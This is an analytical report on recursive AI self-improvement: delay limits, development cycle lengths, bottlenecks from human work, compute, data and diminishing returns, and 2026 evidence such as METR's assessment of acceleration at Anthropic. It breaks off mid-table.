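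### The delay limit

Burtsev arrives at a similar limit by adding a delay to the example of a laboratory's lead. Earlier gains take a time τ (tau), the generation time, to come back in the form of better AI researchers. If R is the reproduction number and the lead grows at a steady proportional rate g, then:

1 + g/s = R e^(−gτ)

Here s is the rate at which the lead would fade without any feedback. It rises in proportion to the overall pace of research, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. If the pace becomes very high, g/s shrinks towards zero and drops out of the equation. What remains gives the limit:

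highest growth rate of a gain = ln R / τ

A gain can multiply by R at most once per cycle. If R is 1.5, a cycle takes 6 months and a lead would fade at a rate of 1 per year without feedback, the lead doubles in about 28 months. With research going ten times as fast, it doubles in about 12 months. Speeding up research further can't bring this below about 10 months, but with a cycle of one month the limit is about 1.7 months.

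| Reproduction number | Fastest doubling, 12-month cycle | Fastest doubling, 6-month cycle | Fastest doubling, 1-month cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 170 months | 85 months | 14 months |
| 1.5 | 21 months | 10 months | 1.7 months |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 3.8 months | 0.6 months |

Shortening the cycle from 6 months to 1 makes the fastest doubling six times as fast, while raising R from 1.5 to 3 makes it less than three times as fast. But a company might not be able to change the cycle length or R without affecting the other. If it shortened its cycles by testing less, fewer of AI's useful ideas might survive into the next model, and R would fall.

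The limit, like the reproduction number, concerns a gain and not progress as a whole. Burtsev also had no measurement of the delay, so the main scenarios assume a plausible value of six months. The scenarios with several laboratories use values from about four months to a year.

### How long real cycles take

AI research involves many development cycles at once, and their lengths vary widely. Ord notes that designing a better scaffold can take seconds, while designing a better way to train models takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the circuits of the most advanced chips, could take decades.

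Evidence on the length of development cycles for whole models is patchy. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated that training a leading model took about three months and that frontier releases were one to two years apart. Releases have since come much closer together. According to Zero Shot Press' *The Recursive Loop*, OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, GPT-5.2 in December and GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, an average of two months apart. GPT-5.3-Codex contributed to its own development.

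| Loop | Approximate time per cycle | What it can improve |
|---|---|---|
| Agent rewrites its scaffold | Seconds at the shortest | Instructions, tools and memory around a fixed model |
| Company releases an updated model | 1–3 months at OpenAI, August 2025 to February 2026 | Part or all of the model |
| Company trains a leading model | About 3 months in early 2025 | The model itself |
| Company develops a new frontier model | 1–2 years in early 2025 | Algorithms, data and model together |
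| Industry builds new chip factories | Years | Supply of computing power |
| Industry replaces its lithography technique | Decades | What kinds of chip are possible |

Generation time runs from when a model begins to help with research to when that help first shows up in a better successor. Release dates don't reveal either point, so the gap between releases can't be used as a measure of generation time. A company can develop several models in parallel and release one every two months even if each takes a year. It can also release a modest update of an existing model under a new number.

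The shortest loops matter less than their speed suggests, because an agent that only redesigns its scaffold probably soon reaches a ceiling. The next large gain then requires a slower loop, such as training a new model.

Cycles could also get longer as AI improves. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to favour what scored well. The blogger Sean Goedecke discusses the worry that harder tasks slow training because each attempt takes longer. If one attempt takes a day and training needs 100 rounds that each build on the last, training takes at least 100 days, however many chips the company owns. But Goedecke notes that AI progress hasn't slowed much so far.

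### Would training time stop an explosion?

Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that speed up the training of their successors. If this could continue forever, and speeds rose quickly enough, infinitely many cycles would take a finite amount of time and growth would be singular. They don't suggest that training could speed up forever. Ord expects training time to reach some minimum, which would end singular growth early but would not prevent a long acceleration before then.

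Forethought estimates how much retraining would slow such an acceleration. Ignoring retraining, its central guess is that software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or higher than ten. A developer can use one more doubling to halve the training time, by training an equally capable model with half the computing power instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace of the whole cycle then doubles after six doublings instead of five, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. If the pace would otherwise have doubled after one doubling, retraining raises the number to two, which is a much bigger delay.

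At this rate, cutting a three-month training run to about a day would use up six or seven doublings of efficiency. The developer would also have to spread training over enough chips at once. If some steps have to happen one after another, training time can't fall in proportion to the efficiency gains, and retraining could delay the acceleration much more than estimated.

The same research note simulates a more abrupt case, in which AI takes over all the research while training runs are still long. The simulation then splits the computing power previously used for training equally between finding better algorithms and continuous retraining. The table shows how long software takes to reach infinity in the model.

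| Doublings before the pace doubles | First doubling with fixed research labour | No retraining | With retraining, first run 30 days | With retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Retraining roughly doubles or triples the duration here, but adds only 20% in the simpler estimate. The estimates differ because gradual automation gives developers time to shorten their training runs before AI takes over research fully. If AI takes over suddenly, developers begin the acceleration with runs that are too long for the new pace, so training time slows a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one.

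Forethought expects progress to reach some other limit before it becomes infinite, so these durations are not forecasts of infinite progress. The simulation reaches infinity only because it assumes a developer can add to a single training run continuously, with no minimum wait before the improved model starts work. It also leaves out improvements that need no new training run, such as better prompts, better tools and more efficient ways to run a model, which could make the early part of an acceleration faster.

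### What measurements can settle

The test for self-sustaining acceleration compares quantities that researchers could in principle measure today, such as how much a 1% gain in efficiency raises the rate of further improvement. Ord shows that such measurements can't settle whether growth will reach a singularity, because that depends on the entire future course of the process. Slow growth in one period can be offset by faster growth later, or the reverse.

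Suppose a company's last three cycles took 12 months, 6 months and 3 months. The next might take 6 weeks, or 3 months might turn out to be the minimum. The record so far is consistent with both. Close to the borderline, even a long record wouldn't help. Ord contrasts two loops, with cycle times of 1/n and 1/n^1.01. Their tenth cycles differ in length by only about 2%, far less than the error in any existing measure of AI progress.

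Ord still counts a measured response above 1 as evidence for an explosion and one below 1 as evidence against. But this evidence is limited and should be combined with evidence on how the response is changing and how far generation times can fall. The limit on generation times is partly an engineering question, and developers already know how long their own training runs take.

The choice of measure can also affect whether growth appears to reach infinity. Replacing a scale with its logarithm can change whether growth is super-exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity. Switching between other measures can change that too. For example, a system that fails on 1% of its tasks completes about 100 tasks per failure. At a failure rate of 0.1% it completes about 1,000, and at zero the number is infinite. A chart of tasks per failure would show a singularity on the day the system became perfectly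 reliable at those tasks, even though the system might still be unable to do many others.

Growth can be dangerous without being singular, or even super-exponential. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. During a two-month safety test, AI would then advance as much as it used to in twenty months.

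## What could slow the loop down

The time each cycle takes would limit the loop even if AI did all the research and never ran short of anything. In practice, people still do part of the work, and research also depends on chips, data and new ideas. A shortage of any of these can slow the acceleration without ending it, and even a shortage that ends it may be temporary.

### Work that still needs people

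Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 days' worth of the work ten times as fast. Those 80 days shrink to 8 and the other 20 stay as they were. The project now takes 28 days, so it runs about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would take 20 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 5 times. If p is the share of the work that AI speeds up and s is how many times faster it does that share, then:

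overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI does 80% of the work, making it another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.8 times. Extending the slower AI to 95% of the work instead raises it to 6.9 times. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay written when AI did little more than routine coding, uses similar arithmetic. It equates automating half of research tasks with doubling the staff, and automating 90% with increasing the staff tenfold. The essay predicts that the speed-up will be spread out over time, since AI won't master every research task at once.

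The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. A laboratory could exceed the limit by doing more of the work AI does easily, such as trying twenty versions of an analysis instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Tadepalli's model allows for this. With the σ Tadepalli uses for the estimates (0.61), 80% automation could raise research capacity to at most about 62 times the original. The difference between 5 and 62 comes entirely from an assumption about how well the work AI does easily can make up for work that remains scarce.

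Automation is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents succeed without help at 79% of the tasks researchers give them in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching those runs, and 25% in writing the code that serves finished models to users. These figures cover only the tasks researchers choose to delegate, so they are not shares of all research.

People also still supply most of the ideas. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and the researchers who worked on its initial training credited every core idea to people, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said their own idea began to work well only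 after Codex suggested a change.

Work that needs people slows AI's self-improvement at any given moment, but it doesn't end the acceleration if the human share of the work shrinks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates how fast that share is shrinking from the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, which has doubled every four to seven months. For capability to keep accelerating, the resulting value must be above 1. The central estimate is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The need for people therefore probably doesn't stop the loop, although the tasks used for the estimate come from software and research, where AI is strongest.

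If human work limited how fast projects could finish, faster agents would stop shortening them, and researchers would spend a growing share of their time on tasks that agents can't do. In the 28-day project, human work has already grown from 20% of the time to 71%. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects hard-to-automate tasks to take up more of its researchers' workload.

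### Computing power for experiments

AI developers test ideas by training models, so they need chips as well as thinking. If the two are substitutes, a team with few chips can choose its experiments more carefully and learn nearly as much. If they are complements, extra thinking without extra chips adds little, like hiring more taxi drivers without buying more taxis.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily computing can replace researchers' labor. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing and companies respond by using 2% more computing per employee, the elasticity is 2. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At zero, research requires labor and computing in fixed proportions.

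Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that the outcome depends on whether this number is above or below 1. If it is above 1, the usual threshold from Jones's equation applies. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips eventually caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In that case, algorithmic progress could accelerate without limit only if ideas became easier to find as research went on. They find this implausible because human researchers could then have set off an intelligence explosion by themselves.

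To estimate the elasticity, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Computing became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. If all that research needs from computing is calculations, the estimated elasticity is 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes.

But research may need experiments close in size to the leading models. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the leading model takes 30 times as many calculations to train, a full-size experiment costs three times as much as before. When Whitfill and Wu count full-size experiments instead of calculations, they get an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which implies fixed proportions.

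The data are too limited to show which version is right, with only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. As they acknowledge, this practically fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, although the second version is supposed to measure how that number responds to prices. The estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research computing on final training runs suggests a ratio of research to training of nine to one. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did. The first version's estimate isn't very stable either. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated computing prices differently.

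Even if chips and labour are complements, the limit on the speed of progress may be high. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought considers an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. Unlimited superintelligent labour would then make software progress about 30 times faster, so a year's progress would take 12 days. The table applies the same formula to other values. In the formula, the weight of computing is roughly its share of research spending.

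| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up if computing has a weight of 1/2 | Greatest speed-up if computing has a weight of 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 512 | 38 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 7.6 |
| 0.67 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Epoch AI's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* works through the borderline case, where the elasticity is exactly 1. There is no ceiling, but AI labour contributes only in proportion to its weight. If computing has two thirds of the weight, as Epoch AI estimates for leading companies, the effective r is a third of λ/β. This lowers all of Epoch AI's central estimates of r to below 1, including those that had pointed to an explosion.

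Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and train twice as many models of a given ability. Research labor and experiments both grow, so the complementarity between them matters much less.

Efficiency gains would not let a laboratory run more experiments if useful experiments have to match the leading model in size. The laboratory would use the same gains to build a better leading model, so its chips would still cover only as many full-size runs as before. How much limited computing power slows the loop therefore depends on how small a useful experiment can be. If a laboratory can learn as much from runs a thousandth of the size, it can do a thousand of them with the computing power of one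 full-size run. AI might also become better than people at predicting large results from small tests.

Some evidence suggests that small tests miss much of the benefit of better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithmic efficiency in initial training improves 2.5-fold a year at the scale of leading models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. So some improvements help only in large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would not help at all until the developer had enough chips to use it. But developers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they were building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for different ones.

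Epoch AI wants experiments to settle this. A laboratory could randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare how many improvements they find, or check how often ideas that work in small models also work in large ones. Epoch AI concedes that a full-scale test needs as much computing power as a leading model, which few organisations have. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

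OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The researchers clearly value the agents highly, but their answers don't measure how much progress more agents would bring without more chips. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026, but the company had been adding chips as well as agents.

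If experiments were the main limit on progress, promising ideas would wait for chips. Adding chips would then increase the number of improvements that pass their tests, but adding agents would not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no significant bottleneck of this or any other kind at Anthropic for the next 12 months, though with little confidence. A computing limit would end an acceleration that relied on software alone, and progress could then speed up again only as fast as new chips arrived. That depends partly on politics. In the first three months of 2026, for example, local opposition stopped at least 20 US data centre projects.

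### Data, and results that are hard to check

AI can produce its own training data when a program can check the answers. A model writes many mathematics problems with solutions, the program discards the wrong ones, and the developer trains the next model on the rest. Coding works much the same way. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* predicted that AI would stall near human level once it had learned what it could from human-written text, but in mathematics and coding, AI no longer depends on such text.

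Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, argues in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that much of AI research relies on skills nobody has written down, such as judging which ideas are promising, coordinating dozens of projects and running enormous computer clusters. Even a model that learns more from each example would need some examples of these skills. Reed imagines every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings takes months, the first attempt to train on them fails, and developers need more time to learn how to use them. Reed expects such frictions to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

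Davidson disagrees, partly because people learn from so little data. A teenager needs around 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, far less than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. If automated researchers found an equally efficient way to learn, a small sample of human work might be enough for each new field. Davidson also expects companies to buy whatever data they need, and they already spend billions of dollars a year on it. The teenager example shows that such learning is possible, but not how long automated researchers would take to discover it. Companies also can't buy expertise immediately. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the number of top specialists available to hire is limited for work such as attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses.

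How much this delays the loop depends on how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite one researcher who argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and another group that mainly credits methods that get more out of the available data. Epoch AI wants to test this by varying the algorithm and the data separately. If better data explains most of the gains, a software loop has less room to improve AI than the efficiency figures suggest.

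Results that are hard to check also slow down everyday research. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and an agent gets it right 46% of the time, which is OpenAI's October 2026 figure for tasks of two to four hours. If the researcher needs an hour to check each result and has to redo the failures from scratch, the task takes 2.6 hours on average, a saving of only 13%. If checking takes five minutes, the average falls to 1.7 hours. Raising the agent's success rate to 80% would do only slightly better, at 1.6 hours, if checking still took an hour. Slow checking is a realistic worry. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work OpenAI's agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

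If data or checking were the main limit, AI would keep improving quickly at tasks that can be checked automatically but barely improve at those that need an expert's judgement. Developers would also have to pay more and more for expert-made data to get the same gain.

### Ideas that get harder to find

The 2020 paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, examined how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a steady rate. Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end, keeping that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each of the roughly 20 doublings took about 15% more research effort than the one before.

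This isn't strong evidence against an intelligence explosion, because research effort doubled only about four times over the same period. That makes r roughly 5, in line with Forethought's figure for chips. The chip loop had no way to turn better chips into more researchers. Ideas becoming harder to find always makes progress slower than it would otherwise be, but it ends the acceleration only if the difficulty grows faster than AI adds to research.

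The balance is much closer for AI itself. Tadepalli's central estimate for the efficiency condition is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and values above 1 support acceleration. Efficiency is the harder of the two conditions to meet in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, and both conditions hold in 49% of them. The result depends mostly on how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving today. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest improvement, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of that rate vary widely, so better measurements would be especially valuable.

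*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests a simpler test: if AI keeps improving only because companies increase their research spending exponentially, that is evidence against a takeoff. But chips also needed exponentially growing research to keep improving, even with an r of about 5, so researchers would have to compare how fast spending grows with how fast AI improves. The need for more research would slow the loop if r turned out to be below 1 once AI did the research.

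### Ceilings and growth spurts

Some algorithms can improve only so much. A kernel is a low-level program that carries out a model's calculations on a chip. If it uses 50% of the chip's capacity, even a perfect rewrite can only double its speed. Halving the unused capacity raises usage to 75% and makes the kernel 1.5 times as fast. The next halving speeds it up by a factor of only 1.17, and the one after that by 1.07.

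A doubling of efficiency is valuable, but it doesn't keep a loop going for long. In the worked example where r is 1.2, one doubling shortens the time to the next from 4 months to about 3.7. By then the kernel can't be improved further, so the next doubling has to come from another part of the system. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude, so a low limit on one component is weak evidence about the limits on the rest.

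Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check. Testing whether a model runs faster is quick, whereas testing a new architecture may require a large training run. The temporary growth spurts they predict are therefore most likely in components that are easy to test. In a model they cite, such a spurt is like picking apples: AI quickly picks everything up to a certain height and then has to grow taller to reach more.

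When a component reaches its ceiling, its growth ends for good, but the loop as a whole may only pause. During a growth spurt, overall efficiency can look just as it would in a self-sustaining acceleration, so researchers would need to track each component separately to tell the two apart. A spurt is close to its end if most of the recent gains come from one component that is approaching its known maximum and the others have hardly improved.

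### Narrow and broad capabilities

An acceleration could be limited to algorithms, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI, and those are unusually easy to practise. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimisation problems, where a program can score each attempt within minutes and the computer can make thousands of attempts. A hospital, by contrast, gets few chances to test a new way of organising its wards, may wait years for the results, and can't easily tell what caused them.

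Efficiency gains show little sign so far of losing their effect on wider abilities. Cunningham and colleagues note that scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen by nearly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing power. They infer that better algorithms, which have much the same effect as more computing power, also bring steady gains. But benchmarks consist mostly of tasks that are easy to score, so progress on other kinds of work could lag without showing up in the index.

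Narrow acceleration could also stall. If AI gets better only at tuning existing methods, it will eventually need a new kind of method, and Reed thinks automated researchers would be particularly weak at finding one. But a system trying only to raise its benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning on the job. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as a way for narrow progress to quickly become broad.

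The gap between narrow and broad abilities doesn't directly slow the software loop, but it delays the effects on the rest of the economy. It also weakens the loop through revenue, because customers won't pay much more for an AI system that has improved mainly at AI research. With such a gap, algorithmic efficiency and coding scores would rise quickly while AI improved slowly at work that only experienced people can judge.

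## How strong the loop is in 2026

The most direct evidence on how much AI speeds up its own development comes from Anthropic's internal data, which the evaluation organisation METR spent 11 weeks examining. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had before October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. Cunningham and colleagues, however, estimate that the loop is still too weak to sustain its own acceleration. Both findings can be right, because the loop can make progress much faster while still depending on a growing supply of people and chips.

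### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency and computing power, counts of code, and the cost of running AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees, according to Mowshowitz.

The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A statistical method called item response theory estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability together, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared on one scale. To detect a change of pace, Anthropic fits two straight lines to the scores, one for the earlier period and one for the later, and divides the second slope by the first. If the index rose by 14 points a year before the break and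 27 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9.

METR's estimate for the period since October 2025 is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By this measure, Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. After also considering the other evidence, METR thinks the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press) mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

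The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. The system card Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the ratio at 1.7. METR arrived at a higher figure because it included newer internal models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training runs ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace hadn't lastingly changed. That argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included, because they continue the steeper trend.

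METR lists several reasons its estimate could be wrong, published in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The estimate could be too high because the index concentrates on tasks whose results are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If Anthropic's normal pace were 20% higher than in those years, for example, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6. The estimate could be too low because some growth rates have recently risen again and the index has sometimes understated how fast models' practical effects were growing.

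Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of the speed-up would help other developers go faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but found it hard to say exactly how much AI contributes.

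METR's independence gives its judgement some weight. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models. METR's staff also hadn't expected a marked acceleration, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

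### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

A company can also speed up by buying more chips, hiring more people or finding an unusually good idea. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, because compute grew no faster than before.

This means that algorithms must have improved by more than the ratio of 1.9 suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4 to 5 times a year since 2010 and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year. If Anthropic matched these averages, with training compute growing 4.5-fold, the combined effect would be the same as computing power growing 13.5-fold a year. For the index to rise 1.9 times as fast, this combined growth would have to be about 140-fold. If training compute still grew only 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold a year, doubling every two and a half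 months instead of every seven and a half. Anthropic's true figures are secret, but the example shows why METR found the result surprising.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of Anthropic's total progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2. AI therefore makes progress about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI. Across METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the whole speed-up, the same calculation gives between 1.2 and 2.1.

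Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic did not yet believe AI had made its research twice as fast as it would be without AI. This could be true even of a company whose pace has doubled since last year, if part of the doubling had other causes. But METR read a private version of Anthropic's risk report, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration overall.

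Other causes probably mattered most near the beginning. METR thinks they played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. Epoch AI compared eight possible growth curves on four public measures of AI ability and found an earlier acceleration in three of them. That acceleration seems to have come from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. AI research assistants need not have caused it, since a new kind of model can raise the pace for a while even if people invented it without much help.

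### What the companies report about automated research

The companies' own figures mostly show how much they use AI. Anthropic reported that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this implies each researcher's output more than doubled (METR, 2026).

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, eliminating coding time would at most double the number of projects, and therefore the amount of code. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code, so they must have used extra code in place of other work. In a standard economic model of such substitution, output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

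The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. AI can write long-winded code, and because coding takes less effort, people write programs they once would have thought not worth the trouble. If the eightfold increase is worth only a fourfold one, the same model gives a doubling of output. If it is worth a twofold one, output rises to 1.4 times its previous level. Kwa acknowledges that other METR staff disagree with the modelling, and one reader objected that a team may test more ideas in code without finding good ones any more often.

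Anthropic also estimates, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, that Claude led 26% of AI development tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. A critic of the company cites the 26% figure in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and people supervised the work. Even if the ratings are accurate, a share of tasks is different from a share of progress, because a routine test and a new training method may each count as one task. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

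OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours has a similar limitation because it covers only work that researchers delegate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of GPT-5.6, which reported that the share of research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth shows what OpenAI was willing to pay for, but the share could still be small if it started near zero.

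AI does well on some research tasks and poorly on others. Cunningham and colleagues report that, in recent system cards, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. In one study they cite, judges rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. Another found weaknesses in how AI chose ideas and carried them out.

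### Why a 12-fold gain in productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express, this was twice the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the company.

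A 12-fold gain across a person's whole job would also be very hard to achieve. If the mix of work stayed the same, AI would have to reduce at least 92% of it to almost no time. People may be answering about the tasks where AI helps most, or counting work they would never have attempted without it.

People are also bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20% (1.25 times their normal speed), but it had increased it by 19% (0.84 times), according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. The slowdown is out of date, because the trial used models from early 2025 and METR (2026) has since found that newer ones do make developers faster. But nothing suggests that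 people have become better at estimating the effect.

METR began a new trial in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI (METR, 2026). Those who benefit most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would underestimate the gain. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find developers willing to work without them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time per task for some participants.

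Surveys with more careful questions produce smaller numbers. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, the median estimates were that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2, depending on the question, and their speed by 3. Speed tends to rise more than value because people quickly finish many small jobs that matter little. Looking back, the respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The upward trend is more believable than either number, because people who exaggerate by a constant factor still report a real rise.

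Anthropic's earlier surveys drew similar criticism. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks exactly what the survey question was and how long people spent answering it, and urges Anthropic to publish its leaders' own estimates with precise definitions. METR (2026) judged that the survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. An outside estimate in *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at only 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a few months later, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

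The 12-fold figure could be accurate without contradicting METR's result. Under Davidson and Houlden's middle values, thinking accounts for only half of software progress, and 12 times as much thinking would make that progress about 2.1 times as fast. Kwa's figure of 2.8 times would make it about 1.4 times as fast.

### Estimates of the loop itself

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing, which none of these figures shows. They put numbers into their condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires the three-part product to exceed 1.

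Their first number is r, the return to research. They take algorithmic efficiency to triple each year and assume research effort has done the same, so r is 1. Their second number is how much AI capability rises with efficiency. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points would have to triple research effort again, so each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%.

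The third number is how much each point adds to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on the gains that AI engineers report. At that rate, 7 points don't quite double research effort. The product is about 0.6, so the loop would have to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the effect of each point has been rising recently.

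The result is sensitive to how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table changes only that rate and keeps all the other original values.

| Growth of algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Gain needed per index point | Strength of the loop at 9% per point |
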